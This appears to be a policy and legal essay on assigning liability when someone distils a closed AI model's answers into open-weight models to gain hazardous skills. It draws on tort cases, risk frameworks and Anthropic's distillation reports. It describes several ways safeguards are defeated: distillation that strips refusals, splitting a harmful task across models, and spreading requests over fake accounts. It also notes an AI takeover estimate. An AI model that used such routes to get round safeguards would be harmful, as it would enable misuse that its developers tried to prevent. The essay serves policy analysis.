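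Despite the 100,000 deaths, Greenblatt declined to advocate against releasing models that can help amateurs make bioweapons. He put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, at roughly 30%, and expected it to cause far more deaths than bioterrorism. He thought open weights reduce that risk because researchers outside the AI companies can study and retrain the models freely, and because the public sees what AI can do. He thought this benefit probably outweighed the deaths, and that a fight with supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. Without that benefit, he would have considered such releases harmful on balance, because he estimated the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubted the other benefits were as large.

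He didn't advocate for the releases either, calling them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He expected open release to become harmful overall once models could speed up progress in AI research by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with small ones. If so, developers could keep the largest models closed and lose little of the research benefit.

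Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, is neutral for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he predicts that governments will ban open models soon after the first serious AI-assisted attack, so he thinks safety advocates would waste their influence by fighting them earlier. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give some warning. He admits that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for the warning to come in time. Even with enough warning, a ban would stop only new releases. The old models would stay in circulation, and people could still improve them by distilling from any better model.

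### What a releaser should foresee

Dombrowski and colleagues believe that responsible developers should keep their models safe under "foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment of open-weight models. Distillation in general is foreseeable to any developer releasing a capable model in 2026, because hobbyists already post retrained Qwen models with titles that name the Claude model used as the teacher.

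*Open Technical Problems*, published in March 2026, identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under adversarial fine-tuning before release. The paper also lists distillation among the modifications that researchers have not yet tried against models trained to resist tampering.

The obvious reply is that a duty to foresee every future teacher would forbid nearly all releases. Whether it would do so depends on which teachers the duty covers. As a condition on release, the testing duty is:

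$$\max_{m \in M} C(m(w)) < \tau$$

Here $w$ is the released weights, $m$ is a modification an outsider might make to them, $C$ measures the hazardous capability of the result, and $\tau$ is the level society won't accept. The argument is about which modifications belong in $M$. If $M$ includes training on any model anyone may ever build, almost every useful base model could fail. If $M$ is limited to training on teachers on sale now, with a stated budget for the attacker and some allowance for progress during the model's useful life, developers can run the test and many models will pass. OpenAI set limits of this kind on the attacker it simulated for gpt-oss.

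So the reply rules out open-ended liability but not a limited duty to test. It also shows that defenders of that duty should state its limits, because "foreseeable" alone could mean almost anything.

Legal scholarship gives some support to the limited version. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, as the main basis for suing AI developers, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. This matters for open weights because much of their benefit goes to people other than the developer. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. A company that could be sued over dangers it knew about has a reason not to try distilling a stronger model into its own. A mandatory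 test removes that choice, and Ramakrishnan concludes that AI needs regulation before harm occurs as well as liability afterwards.

### The safety margin in the November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, comes close to a working version of the testing duty. A closed model counts as dangerous if it crosses a threshold as its developer deploys it, with refusals and monitoring in place. An open-weight model counts as dangerous if a well-resourced actor could get it across the same threshold by fine-tuning. In practice, the open model has to stop at a lower level on release day:

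$$C(w) < \tau - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a margin for what later changes might add. Tse and colleagues don't use this notation or give $\delta$ a number. They ask developers for an overall judgment that weighs the model's capability against where people will run it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. A model might then be acceptable in a country where suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA and unacceptable in one where they don't.

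The judgment places each model in one of three zones. A developer may publish the weights in full only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and any modified versions others might make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the middle zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access, as Z.AI did at first with GLM-5.3. In the highest zone, it should suspend the release.

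The framework covers distillation only partly. Tse and colleagues name it once, in a list of techniques that can defeat safeguards built into the weights. Distillation that teaches the model new skills is a different problem. Their well-resourced actor has proprietary data, which might include a stronger model's outputs, but they don't specify this. Under the framework, developers should test again when they change the training data, the architecture, the tools the model can use or the way they release it. These are all changes the developer makes, so the arrival of a much better closed model would not prompt a new test. A periodic review of capability trends might catch it, but only in time for the next release.

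Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This is sensible if the concern is what the model can already do. It may be a mistake for distillation, because a model far behind the frontier may have the most to learn from a frontier teacher. A small model may be unable to learn much from such a teacher, but only a test would show that. Tse and colleagues leave open who bears responsibility once someone has modified a model for harm, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

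### Amodei's position in July 2026

By July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the performance of the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry letter urged them not to restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company not to join the campaign and was accused of wanting to shield its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website.

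Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. His secondary fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thought open weights might increase this danger because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw.

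To address the second danger, he proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought the tests should determine whether open models are riskier. He rejected the industry letter's view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defense would take years.

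Amodei discussed distillation in the post only in connection with the first fear. He argued that it lets Chinese companies build much better models than their limited supply of chips would allow, bringing them within a few months of the American frontier. He wanted the government to deter "industrial-scale" operations. Many of the companies involved publish their weights, but he considered this "far less relevant" than the support they receive from an authoritarian state. He therefore held distillers responsible and asked open developers only to pass the same tests as everyone else.

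A third party who retrains a published model on a closed model's answers escapes both measures. The operation is too small to count as industrial-scale, and the base model may have passed its test honestly. The test would miss capabilities added later unless testers also tried retraining the model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei did not propose this, so his position is compatible with the testing duty but doesn't extend it to distillation. Alexander also points out that Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities and did not say what should happen when open models gain dangerous hacking skills, which the industry expects within a year.

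Closed developers can foresee distillation at least as well as open ones. Anthropic publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation five months before Amodei's post. If knowing that strangers will combine the two models is enough to make a developer responsible, then the API's developer is responsible along with the releaser. Foreseeability therefore doesn't justify holding only the releaser responsible. But it doesn't excuse the open developer from testing either, since two parties can each have a duty to prevent the same harm. Buytaert gives the example of a drunk driver. In many American states, the bar that served him when he was visibly drunk can also be liable for the crash.

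## The case for charging the closed model's API

In distillation, the closed developer is like the bar in Buytaert's example. It sells something that most customers use harmlessly, but one goes on to do damage with it. Those who would assign the risk to the API argue that the distilled model's added danger came from what the closed developer sold, and that the developer could have noticed.

People have argued parts of this case more often than the whole. Kaunismaa and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, come among the closest to making it in full. They conclude that "strongly safeguarded models can also increase ecosystem-level risks", which are dangers that come from several models being available at once. But they suggest that both sides could act: closed providers could vet customers who want advanced scientific help, and open developers could test before release how much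 their model gains from training on a closed model's outputs.

Defenders of open weights had an obvious reason in July 2026 to attribute distillation risk to the closed model's API, since this would have moved attention from their releases to the closed companies. The signatories of the industry letter defended distillation instead. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), they describe it as a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They could not have blamed closed developers for the danger that distillation adds without first agreeing that it adds some. Several signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and later OpenAI, also sell access to closed models. The closed developers blamed the distillers, as Amodei did in his post for Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports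 that OpenAI had also warned against distillation. Neither camp stood to gain from blaming the API, which may be why the argument got so little attention.

### Where the added skill comes from

Suppose a base model can do a hazardous task only after distillation. The distiller started with public weights and added only the answers he bought. On this argument, the new skill came from the teacher.

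Closed developers describe distillation in much the same way when they complain about it. The Frontier Model Forum's February brief refers to "knowledge and capability transfer" from teacher to student. A company that seeks protection by claiming a skill as its own can't easily deny responsibility for that skill's dangers.

Nathan Lambert thinks people overrate how much the teacher model contributes. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that distillation mostly happens early in post-training, when a developer trains a model to imitate good answers to about a million prompts. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert finds that this later work accounts for a growing share of the final performance, so distillation matters less than it used to.

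This is a good answer to the claim that leading Chinese models are mere copies, but it is weaker against the danger of a third party retraining a finished model, because the open developer has already done the later work and released it. Lambert also thinks distillation is probably most useful when a model moves into a new field where the American labs are far ahead. His example is a physics benchmark, but a hazardous specialty that an open developer had filtered out of the training data would also fit.

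Another problem with holding a skill's source responsible for it is that the teacher model also got its skills from somewhere. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, points out that frontier developers trained their models on whatever text they could get. For Anthropic, that included pirated books, over which it later paid a large settlement. He regards distillation as a similar kind of learning. If origin settled the matter, chemistry textbook writers would share responsibility for a model that learned chemistry from their books, which nobody proposes.

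A critic of the API can reply that a teacher model, unlike the textbooks, writes worked answers to thousands of questions in a form ready for training. The argument from origin therefore depends on how much better those answers are than the distiller's next-best source, which we can't determine from the argument alone.

### What the provider sees, controls and earns

The developer of a closed model, or its reseller, can look for distillers while they are still collecting data. In February 2026, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

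That investigation supports both sides. Anthropic had the records it needed to find the campaigns, but the customers had lied to it and had already collected the model's answers. The campaigns averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, a number a busy honest customer could easily reach.

A provider that was deceived has a good defense against blame, but a weaker one against a duty to look for deception, especially after Anthropic told the whole industry in February how the distillers worked. That duty could only require reasonable effort, since no provider will catch every false account. A provider also can't claim it was deceived when a hobbyist buys 8,000 answers under his own name.

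The closed developer can also change or withdraw its model after launch, which an open developer cannot do with weights it has released. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard against customers who were using it to build rival frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's original explanation that the model would become less effective for these customers without telling them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company replaced this within two days with a visible safeguard that passes such requests to an older model. Masnick mentions that Fable 5 then went offline for a while because of objections from the US government.

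The closed developer is easier to hold responsible for future sales because it can keep revising its decision to sell, and each time it knows which open weights are in circulation, though it can do nothing about answers it has already sold.

A common principle is that a business should bear the costs of the risks it profits from, since it will otherwise sell too much of the risky product. The distiller pays the closed developer for every answer and usually pays the open developer nothing, so it seems natural to collect the cost of prevention at the closed model's API.

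Dangerous distillation probably brings in a tiny part of an API's revenue, and if the API were charged with the risk, honest customers would bear most of the burden through higher prices or more refusals. Closed developers have a strong commercial reason to stop large rivals from distilling their models, because they lose money when a distiller builds a competing product. They have much less reason to worry about an amateur whose model competes with nothing they sell. Charging the API with the risk would give them a reason to worry about the amateur too.

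Assigning distillation risk to the closed model's API would also be harder to dismiss as self-interest. Axios reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture in the scrutiny of open models, because safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Assigning the risk to the API would place the burden on those same companies, though they might still benefit overall if smaller providers couldn't afford the checks.

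### A better teacher for the same weights

The chemistry experiments of Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that a new closed model can make an old open one more dangerous. Only the closed developer has changed anything, so there is a good case for attributing the added risk to it. CNAS (2026) describes a similar process on a national scale, with Chinese developers "lock[ing] in gains" from each generation of American models they distil, although it treats this as wrongdoing by the distillers.

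The argument also fits the principle that responsibility should rise with capability. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a short commentary prompted by AI hacking incidents, describes capable models as "the source of the hazard" and concludes that whoever deploys a stronger one needs stronger controls. The commentary isn't about distillation and is at least as critical of open weights, which it describes as impossible to observe or revoke. But if the principle covers a model's own actions, there is no obvious reason to exclude the capabilities other models gain from training on its outputs.

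But a stronger model is not always a better teacher. Lambert reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their training data as well as their weights, have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models. The best teacher has often been a smaller model that nobody expected to do well. For the same reason, he doubts that distillation depends on the newest American models. He also thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

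Lambert's evidence is compatible with the chemistry result, because the first concerns teaching a model to reason in general and the second concerns improving its answers in a narrow field. A closed developer therefore can't know whether its new model makes existing weights more dangerous without testing it.

### Harmless answers in bulk

American pharmacies limit how much of certain cold medicines one customer can buy because a few hundred packets can supply an illegal drug laboratory. A pharmacist who checked only whether each packet was safe to take would approve even those bulk sales.

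A safeguard that checks answers one at a time has the same weakness. Let $d(y)$ be the danger of an answer $y$ read by itself, and suppose the safeguard lets through any answer with $d(y) < \epsilon$. A distiller collects many permitted answers, $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}$, and trains the weights $w$ on them. If $C$ again measures hazardous capability, the answers together add

$$U(Y, w) = C(\mathrm{train}(w, Y)) - C(w)$$

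Keeping every $d(y_i)$ below $\epsilon$ does not bound $U$. A model trained on the answers learns what they have in common, such as how to plan a procedure or spot a mistake, even if no single answer spells it out. $U$ also depends on $w$, which the safeguard does not check.

Kaunismaa and colleagues group this attack with others that combine models. In one that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated in 2025, the attacker divides a harmful task into pieces and sends each piece to whichever model will do it. That attacker has to return to the closed model for every new task, which gives the model's developer repeated chances to notice. A distiller needs the closed model only while collecting answers, and can then work on his own machine for as long as he likes.

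One objection is that the answers are harmless, and that students, engineers and drug companies need them. Withholding them all would do great damage to prevent a rare misuse. Even narrower measures affect honest people. Interconnects accepts that Anthropic's first safeguard against building rival models would affect few users, but expresses concern that those few include people who help others understand and use AI.

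This objection is convincing against a duty to refuse ordinary scientific questions, but much less so against a duty to monitor what a customer is collecting over time. The pharmacy rules don't treat cold medicine as a poison, and most people with colds hardly notice them. But a drug laboratory can get around the rules by sending many people to buy a little each, just as a distiller can spread requests over many accounts.

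### What a closed developer would have to assess

A closed developer's risk assessment usually concerns what people can do with its own model. If the API is to answer for distillation, the assessment also has to cover what the model's outputs can do for other models. The limited testing duty for open developers has a counterpart here:

$$\max_{w \in W,\; Y \in B} C(\mathrm{train}(w, Y)) < \tau$$

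$W$ is the set of weights that anyone can download, $B$ is the set of answer collections that a distiller with a stated budget could obtain despite the safeguards, and $\tau$ is the level society won't accept. Some open weights may already be near or above $\tau$. The closed developer should be responsible only for the increase $U$, so it has to test each open model before and after distillation.

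In one respect, this test is easier for a closed developer than for an open one. Before launching a new model, a closed developer can download the best open weights and train them on the new model's answers. An open developer has to guess how training on answers from next year's models will change its weights.

Anthropic partly attributed distillation risk to the closed model's API in three documents in 2026. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the main catastrophic risks from the company's models as low or very low. The report defined the models' marginal risk as the risk beyond what other developers' systems already pose, which captures little of the harm that requires two companies' models. But a later section listed distillation among the ways Anthropic may be adding to global risk, because other developers could use it to build similarly dangerous models without similar safeguards.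 The report described such effects as "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk.

That is a significant but limited admission from a closed developer. Anthropic considered the effect hard to quantify and gave no estimate. It was also unsure whether speeding up AI development does more harm than good, since faster progress might, for example, help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian governments. Its concern was with other companies that develop AI, which would hardly include an amateur with a downloaded model.

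By June the concern had affected a product. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed distillation attempts among what its new classifiers detect, and it quoted the worry from February to justify a separate safeguard against building rival models. When a request triggers one of the classifiers in Anthropic's chat applications, the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. API customers get a refusal unless they have chosen the same fallback. A suspected distiller may therefore lose Fable 5 but still have a very capable teacher model, so the classifiers limit the newest model's added contribution to distillation more than the total contribution of Anthropic's models.

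*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, explains that Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if the distiller obtained roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brought a real improvement in coding, offensive hacking or biology. To test its defenses, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its own service. The defenses clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The defenses covered only Fable 5 at that point, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to evade them.

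This comes close to measuring $U$ and shows that a closed developer can measure it. But Anthropic was testing its defenses, and a smaller improvement can still be dangerous. To satisfy the condition above, Anthropic would have to compare the remaining improvement with a limit set in advance.

The volume condition may also be set too high. The distiller who put Claude-style reasoning into a Qwen model used about 8,000 samples, and Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers in most of their experiments. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since an AI agent's transcript can contain far more text than a single answer. But a developer that looks only for very large collections could miss small ones aimed at a single hazardous subject.

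### The same outputs without open weights

In the invented example, withdrawing either the open release or the API prevents most of the harm. A closed developer can argue that its outputs would be far less dangerous without open weights to train, but the open developer can make the same argument about the API. If that argument excuses one developer, it excuses both, and neither is responsible for the harm that comes from combining the two models.

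The argument that distillation risk belongs to the open-weight release also fails for distillers who build their own base models. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't need another company's weights to use Claude's answers. Withdrawing every open model would be an inconvenience to them, but they could still buy those answers, the main input to distillation, through the API.

A world without open weights is no longer an option. But nobody yet has the outputs of a closed model that launches next month. When its developer decides how to sell them, it has to plan for the customers and downloadable models that already exist. An open developer likewise has to plan for existing APIs before its next release.

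The comparison would change if distillers stopped needing closed teachers. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from, because people can modify them freely, and that distillers could then do without the Claude and GPT services. Withdrawing a closed API would then prevent very little distillation, because distillers would run an open-weight teacher on their own machines, where no company would see the requests.

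## The case for charging the distiller, or all parties jointly

The distiller has to collect the teacher model's answers and train another model on them, whether the teacher is open-weight or behind a closed API. He is the only party who knows which two models he is combining and what he wants the result to do. He also decides whether it will refuse dangerous requests and whether to publish it. The developers of the two models lawfully supplied products that most people use harmlessly. On this view, the distiller alone should answer for the danger he creates, just as a burglar, and not the shop that sold him a crowbar, answers for a break-in.

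Penalizing the distiller for dangerous distillation spares the researchers and ordinary customers who would bear part of any burden placed on the open release or the API. The rival position is that the harm needed the distiller, the open-weight developer and the API provider, so all three should be jointly responsible for the whole of it. Both positions have problems when one distilled model becomes the teacher of another, and when nobody can find the distiller.

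### Anthropic's case against the distillers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and a little over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

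If this account is accurate, the companies knew what they were doing. The evidence of danger is weaker, because Anthropic reported no tests of the finished models to support its warning that they would probably lose their safeguards and that open release would multiply the risk. The skills it listed were general, though coding skill can help a hacker.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add a restriction, which complicates Anthropic's claim that distilled models generally lack safeguards. Distillers' choice of which restraints to teach is a better reason to hold them responsible than that general claim.

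The three companies also differ from a lone distiller because they build and publish their own models. The multiplied risk that worries Anthropic comes from publishing, which would be just as dangerous if a company had developed the same skills without Claude. Charging the three companies only as distillers ignores the fact that they also publish models.

The public replies came mostly after a second accusation. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered on X the next day. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft'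 by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes his joke that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Moonshot may have had somewhat longer, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 in June, before it went offline for a while. Xian's point also doesn't address the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, which took place before Fable 5 existed.

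China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations baseless and a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that, after the American agencies' advisory in September, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's denial that Chinese companies did it is consistent with its defense of the practice, but the two together are not very reassuring.

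Several AI experts quoted by Shen objected that using a model's outputs can't be theft of intellectual property because the outputs aren't under copyright. They may be right about the law, but like the ministry, they were responding to a charge of theft, not to the question of whether the resulting models kept any safeguards.

### Abusing an API and distilling from it

Nathan Lambert blames a few Chinese companies for how they got Claude's outputs, not for distilling, and thinks Anthropic blurred the two. In Interconnects, he calls Anthropic's description of distillation "clever" because it acknowledges that the technique is legitimate and says some people use it illicitly, but doesn't explain that the illicit cases often involve separate misconduct such as hacking or false identities. Distillation itself is standard practice. For example, the Olmo models that Lambert helped build at the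 Allen Institute were trained on outputs from both open and closed models.

His concern is partly practical. If lawmakers treat distillation as an attack, he expects them to make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use in the United States. Western academics and small companies depend on those models, and he thinks replacing them would take at least six months, by which time many researchers would have moved elsewhere. In a later, sharper essay for Interconnects, he calls the campaign against distillation largely regulatory capture, because the proposed remedies mostly benefit the companies asking for them. He concludes that doing nothing for now is fine.

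Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants American companies to distil more. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) collects his remarks from September. Asked about Chinese distillation, he said "I would do nothing", and he proposed that smaller American open-weight labs train on the outputs of American frontier models as ordinary customers, without stolen credentials. Tan considers it overreach for a company to dictate what customers do with the answers they buy, especially when it trained its own models on other people's work without asking. He also fears a single company controlling the most powerful AI. He would like regulators to walk what he calls "a tightrope", keeping open models widely available while closed ones still earn enough of a premium to survive.

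In July, the technology analyst Ben Thompson had suggested achieving something similar through a law that would make collecting training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thinks stopping distillation is nearly impossible because it consists of querying an API.

Under either proposal, a distiller could act openly and still produce a dangerous model, so a case against him based only on lying to get an account would not address that danger. A better case rests on what he makes. Anyone who trains a capable model on a stronger model's answers could have a duty to check what it can now do, and to keep it private if the results are alarming. This duty would apply to Moonshot, to an American start-up that pays full price, and to a hobbyist with 8,000 samples, although a reasonable check would differ greatly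 between them.

Tan's proposal has one advantage for safety, because a court or a regulator can trace customers who buy access openly. Thompson's law would also weaken the case against the API, since a provider could hardly be at fault for selling outputs to distillers if the law forbade it to refuse them. The provider would need an exception that let it refuse customers on safety grounds, and closed developers would be strongly tempted to use it against competitors.

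### When a deliberate act breaks the chain

Lawyers have long argued over whether one person's deliberate wrong excuses someone who made it possible. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, an intervening actor is a third party whose act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a court decides that the act relieves the defendant of liability, it calls the act a superseding cause.

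In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.*, a Kentucky case from 1910, a railroad's derailed tank car spilled gasoline into a street. A man struck a match and caused an explosion. He said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he meant to start a fire. The court held that the railroad might have to pay if the man had been careless, but not if he had been malicious, because the railroad had no reason to expect arson. A distiller who wants a weapon resembles an arsonist, so on this reasoning neither the open developer nor the closed one would be liable for what the distiller did.

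An English court reached the opposite result in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took the client's jewelry. The court made the decorator pay even though the thief had acted deliberately, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, gives the same rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). If the defendant's conduct is negligent partly because a third person is likely to act in a certain way, that person's act doesn't excuse the defendant, even if the act is a crime.

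Foreseeing a crime is not enough to create liability under this rule. A hardware shop can foresee that burglars will buy a few of its crowbars, but it may still sell them because no reasonable precaution would separate the burglars from other customers. Both developers can likewise foresee distillation in general, but the distiller's act excuses each of them unless it neglected a precaution that a careful developer in its position would have taken.

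An open developer has a good claim that a later distiller broke the chain of causation if, before release, it retrained its model on a current teacher model's answers and found little added danger. The claim is weaker if the developer never ran this test. A closed provider has a better defense if thousands of false accounts deceived it than if its own staff flagged a customer for collecting answers on hazardous chemistry and it kept selling to him. In the second case, the provider had reason to suspect that the customer meant harm.

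The intervening-actor argument therefore protects careful developers but offers careless ones very little protection. It can't support the blanket claim that open weights and API access are lawful inputs and that the distiller alone is responsible for what follows. It also depends on what counts as a reasonable precaution, which depends partly on who can prevent the harm most easily.

### One harm and several wrongdoers

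If more than one party was careless, a court has to decide how much each pays. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), a landowner said that two companies' pipelines had leaked salt water into his lake at about the same time and killed his fish. Nobody could tell how much of the damage each company had caused. The Texas Supreme Court held that when separate wrongs combine to cause an injury that nobody can reasonably divide among the wrongdoers, each is liable for all of it.

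Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of the wrongdoers but can't collect it twice. Whoever pays can usually seek a contribution from the others. Many American states have limited the rule, often by making a defendant with a small share of the fault pay only that share.

Joint liability seems to suit distillation. If someone uses a distilled model to attack a hospital's computers, the damage can't be split into a part caused by the base model and a part caused by the teacher's answers. Under joint liability, a court can decide the victim's claim without working out each party's causal share. The wrongdoers can argue about shares among themselves afterwards, and they know far more than the victim about their own models.

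But joint liability applies only to parties who are already liable, and it doesn't make a party liable merely for contributing to a harm. The oil-field companies in *Landers* had no right to leak salt water into someone else's lake. A developer that publishes weights after careful testing has done nothing comparable, and neither has a provider that sells chemistry answers to students.

A related argument from AI safety research tries to fill this gap. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argue that developers can't establish safety by examining each model alone, because people can misuse combinations of models that are individually safe. To put this in the earlier notation, let $C(S)$ be the hazardous capability of someone who can use every model in the set $S$. Even if every single model passes the test

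$$C(\{m_i\}) < \tau$$

it doesn't follow that

$$C(\{m_1, \dots, m_n\}) < \tau$$

Safety is then a property of the whole set of available models, and a developer who adds a model changes the set.

This is correct, and the invented example in which two modest risks combine into a large one has the same structure. It doesn't follow that every developer is equally responsible for the set. Bleach and ammonia are both household cleaners, and mixing them produces a poisonous gas. Manufacturers put warnings about mixing on the bottles. This seems about right, because each manufacturer has a duty to take the other product into account even though neither product is defective. But a warning wouldn't prevent distillation, because the distiller is combining the two models on purpose.

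Joint responsibility is therefore most defensible as a set of separate, overlapping duties. The open developer tests its model with current teachers, the closed developer tests its outputs on current open weights, and the distiller checks the model it produces. Any party that neglects its duty can be liable for all of the resulting harm. Anthropic came close to this view of prevention when it wrote that no company could solve the problem alone and began sharing technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. But it proposed cooperation against distillers and did not suggest that closed developers should share liability with them.

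When parties share duties, each may rely on the others. An open developer may skip an expensive test because the closed provider is monitoring its customers, while the provider may monitor them less closely because the open developer is supposed to test. Holding each party fully liable discourages this, since no party can reduce its liability by pointing to another's failure. But it also makes each developer partly an insurer of companies it doesn't control.

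### Chains of distillation

Suppose a company distils closed model A into its own model, B, and publishes B's weights. A start-up then trains model C on B's answers and publishes C's weights too, and somebody uses C to do serious harm.

"The distiller" could now mean either B's developer or the start-up. B's developer may have breached A's terms by deceiving its provider, but the start-up never accepted those terms and may have used B exactly as its license allows. Nvidia is roughly in the start-up's position with its Nemotron models. If the charge depends on how someone obtained the outputs, B's developer is solely responsible, even if the start-up removed the last safeguards. If it depends on what someone made, the start-up is responsible for C, and B's developer shares that responsibility only if it should have guarded against such use of B.

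B's developer will find it hard to call the start-up an unforeseeable intervening actor, because it published the weights for other people to build on, and many open licenses expressly permit distillation. A's provider has a better argument, because two independent companies made decisions after it sold the outputs, and one of them may have lied to it. But Anthropic predicted the first part of this chain in February, when it warned that open release would multiply the risk from distilled models. A provider that makes such a prediction can't later claim the chain was unimaginable, though it can still argue that it acted reasonably at the only stage it controlled.

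If nobody in the chain took reasonable care, a joint approach would make A's provider, B's developer, the start-up and whoever used C each liable for the whole harm. This is convenient for the victim, but the list of defendants could keep growing in both directions, since A's developer may have used an earlier model to produce training data and the start-up's model may become a teacher too. Courts usually limit such lists by holding a defendant liable only for the kind of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. Under that limit, A's provider would be liable if it had ignored signs that someone was collecting dangerous skills, but not merely because C was indirectly derived from A.

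Proving the ancestry can also be difficult. Some critics suspect that open-weight models serve to pass on the skills of Claude and GPT to people who never use either model's API, which Lambert calls the "distillation washing" argument. Lambert thinks the argument is weaker because it is unclear which models make the best teachers. To show that A contributed to C's dangerous skill, an investigator would ideally retrain B without A's answers and then retrain C on the new B. Few people outside the largest AI companies could afford to do this with a model the size of Kimi K3, which Chow reports has 2.8 trillion parameters.

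Holding each party responsible for its own decisions works better than looking for a single culprit. B's developer knew what it was publishing, and the start-up could test C before releasing it. Their duties don't depend on what A contributed, so a court could enforce them without tracing C's skills back through two rounds of training. The court would need that full history only for a claim against A's provider.

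### When the distiller is out of reach

The main weakness of charging only the distiller is that the distiller may be impossible to identify. Someone can download weights, train them at home and post the result under a false name. A penalty won't deter distillers who don't expect to pay it, and victims can't collect from distillers they can't find.

A foreign company is easier to identify but may be no easier to punish. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep abusing American APIs even if the United States bans it, and compares this with Chinese video and image models, which use copyrighted material more freely than American companies dare to. Washington could restrict the Chinese models themselves, but much of the harm would fall on Americans who had no part in the distillation. In July, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models,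 according to China's Ministry of Commerce, which welcomed the support.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi, an academic whose own research relies on open models, makes a related point in favor of closed ones. He points out that the victim of a hacking model is better off with a company to hold liable, and that the model-sharing company Hugging Face had one. When an anonymous person runs a distilled model on his own machine, there may be no such company unless the law makes one of the developers liable.

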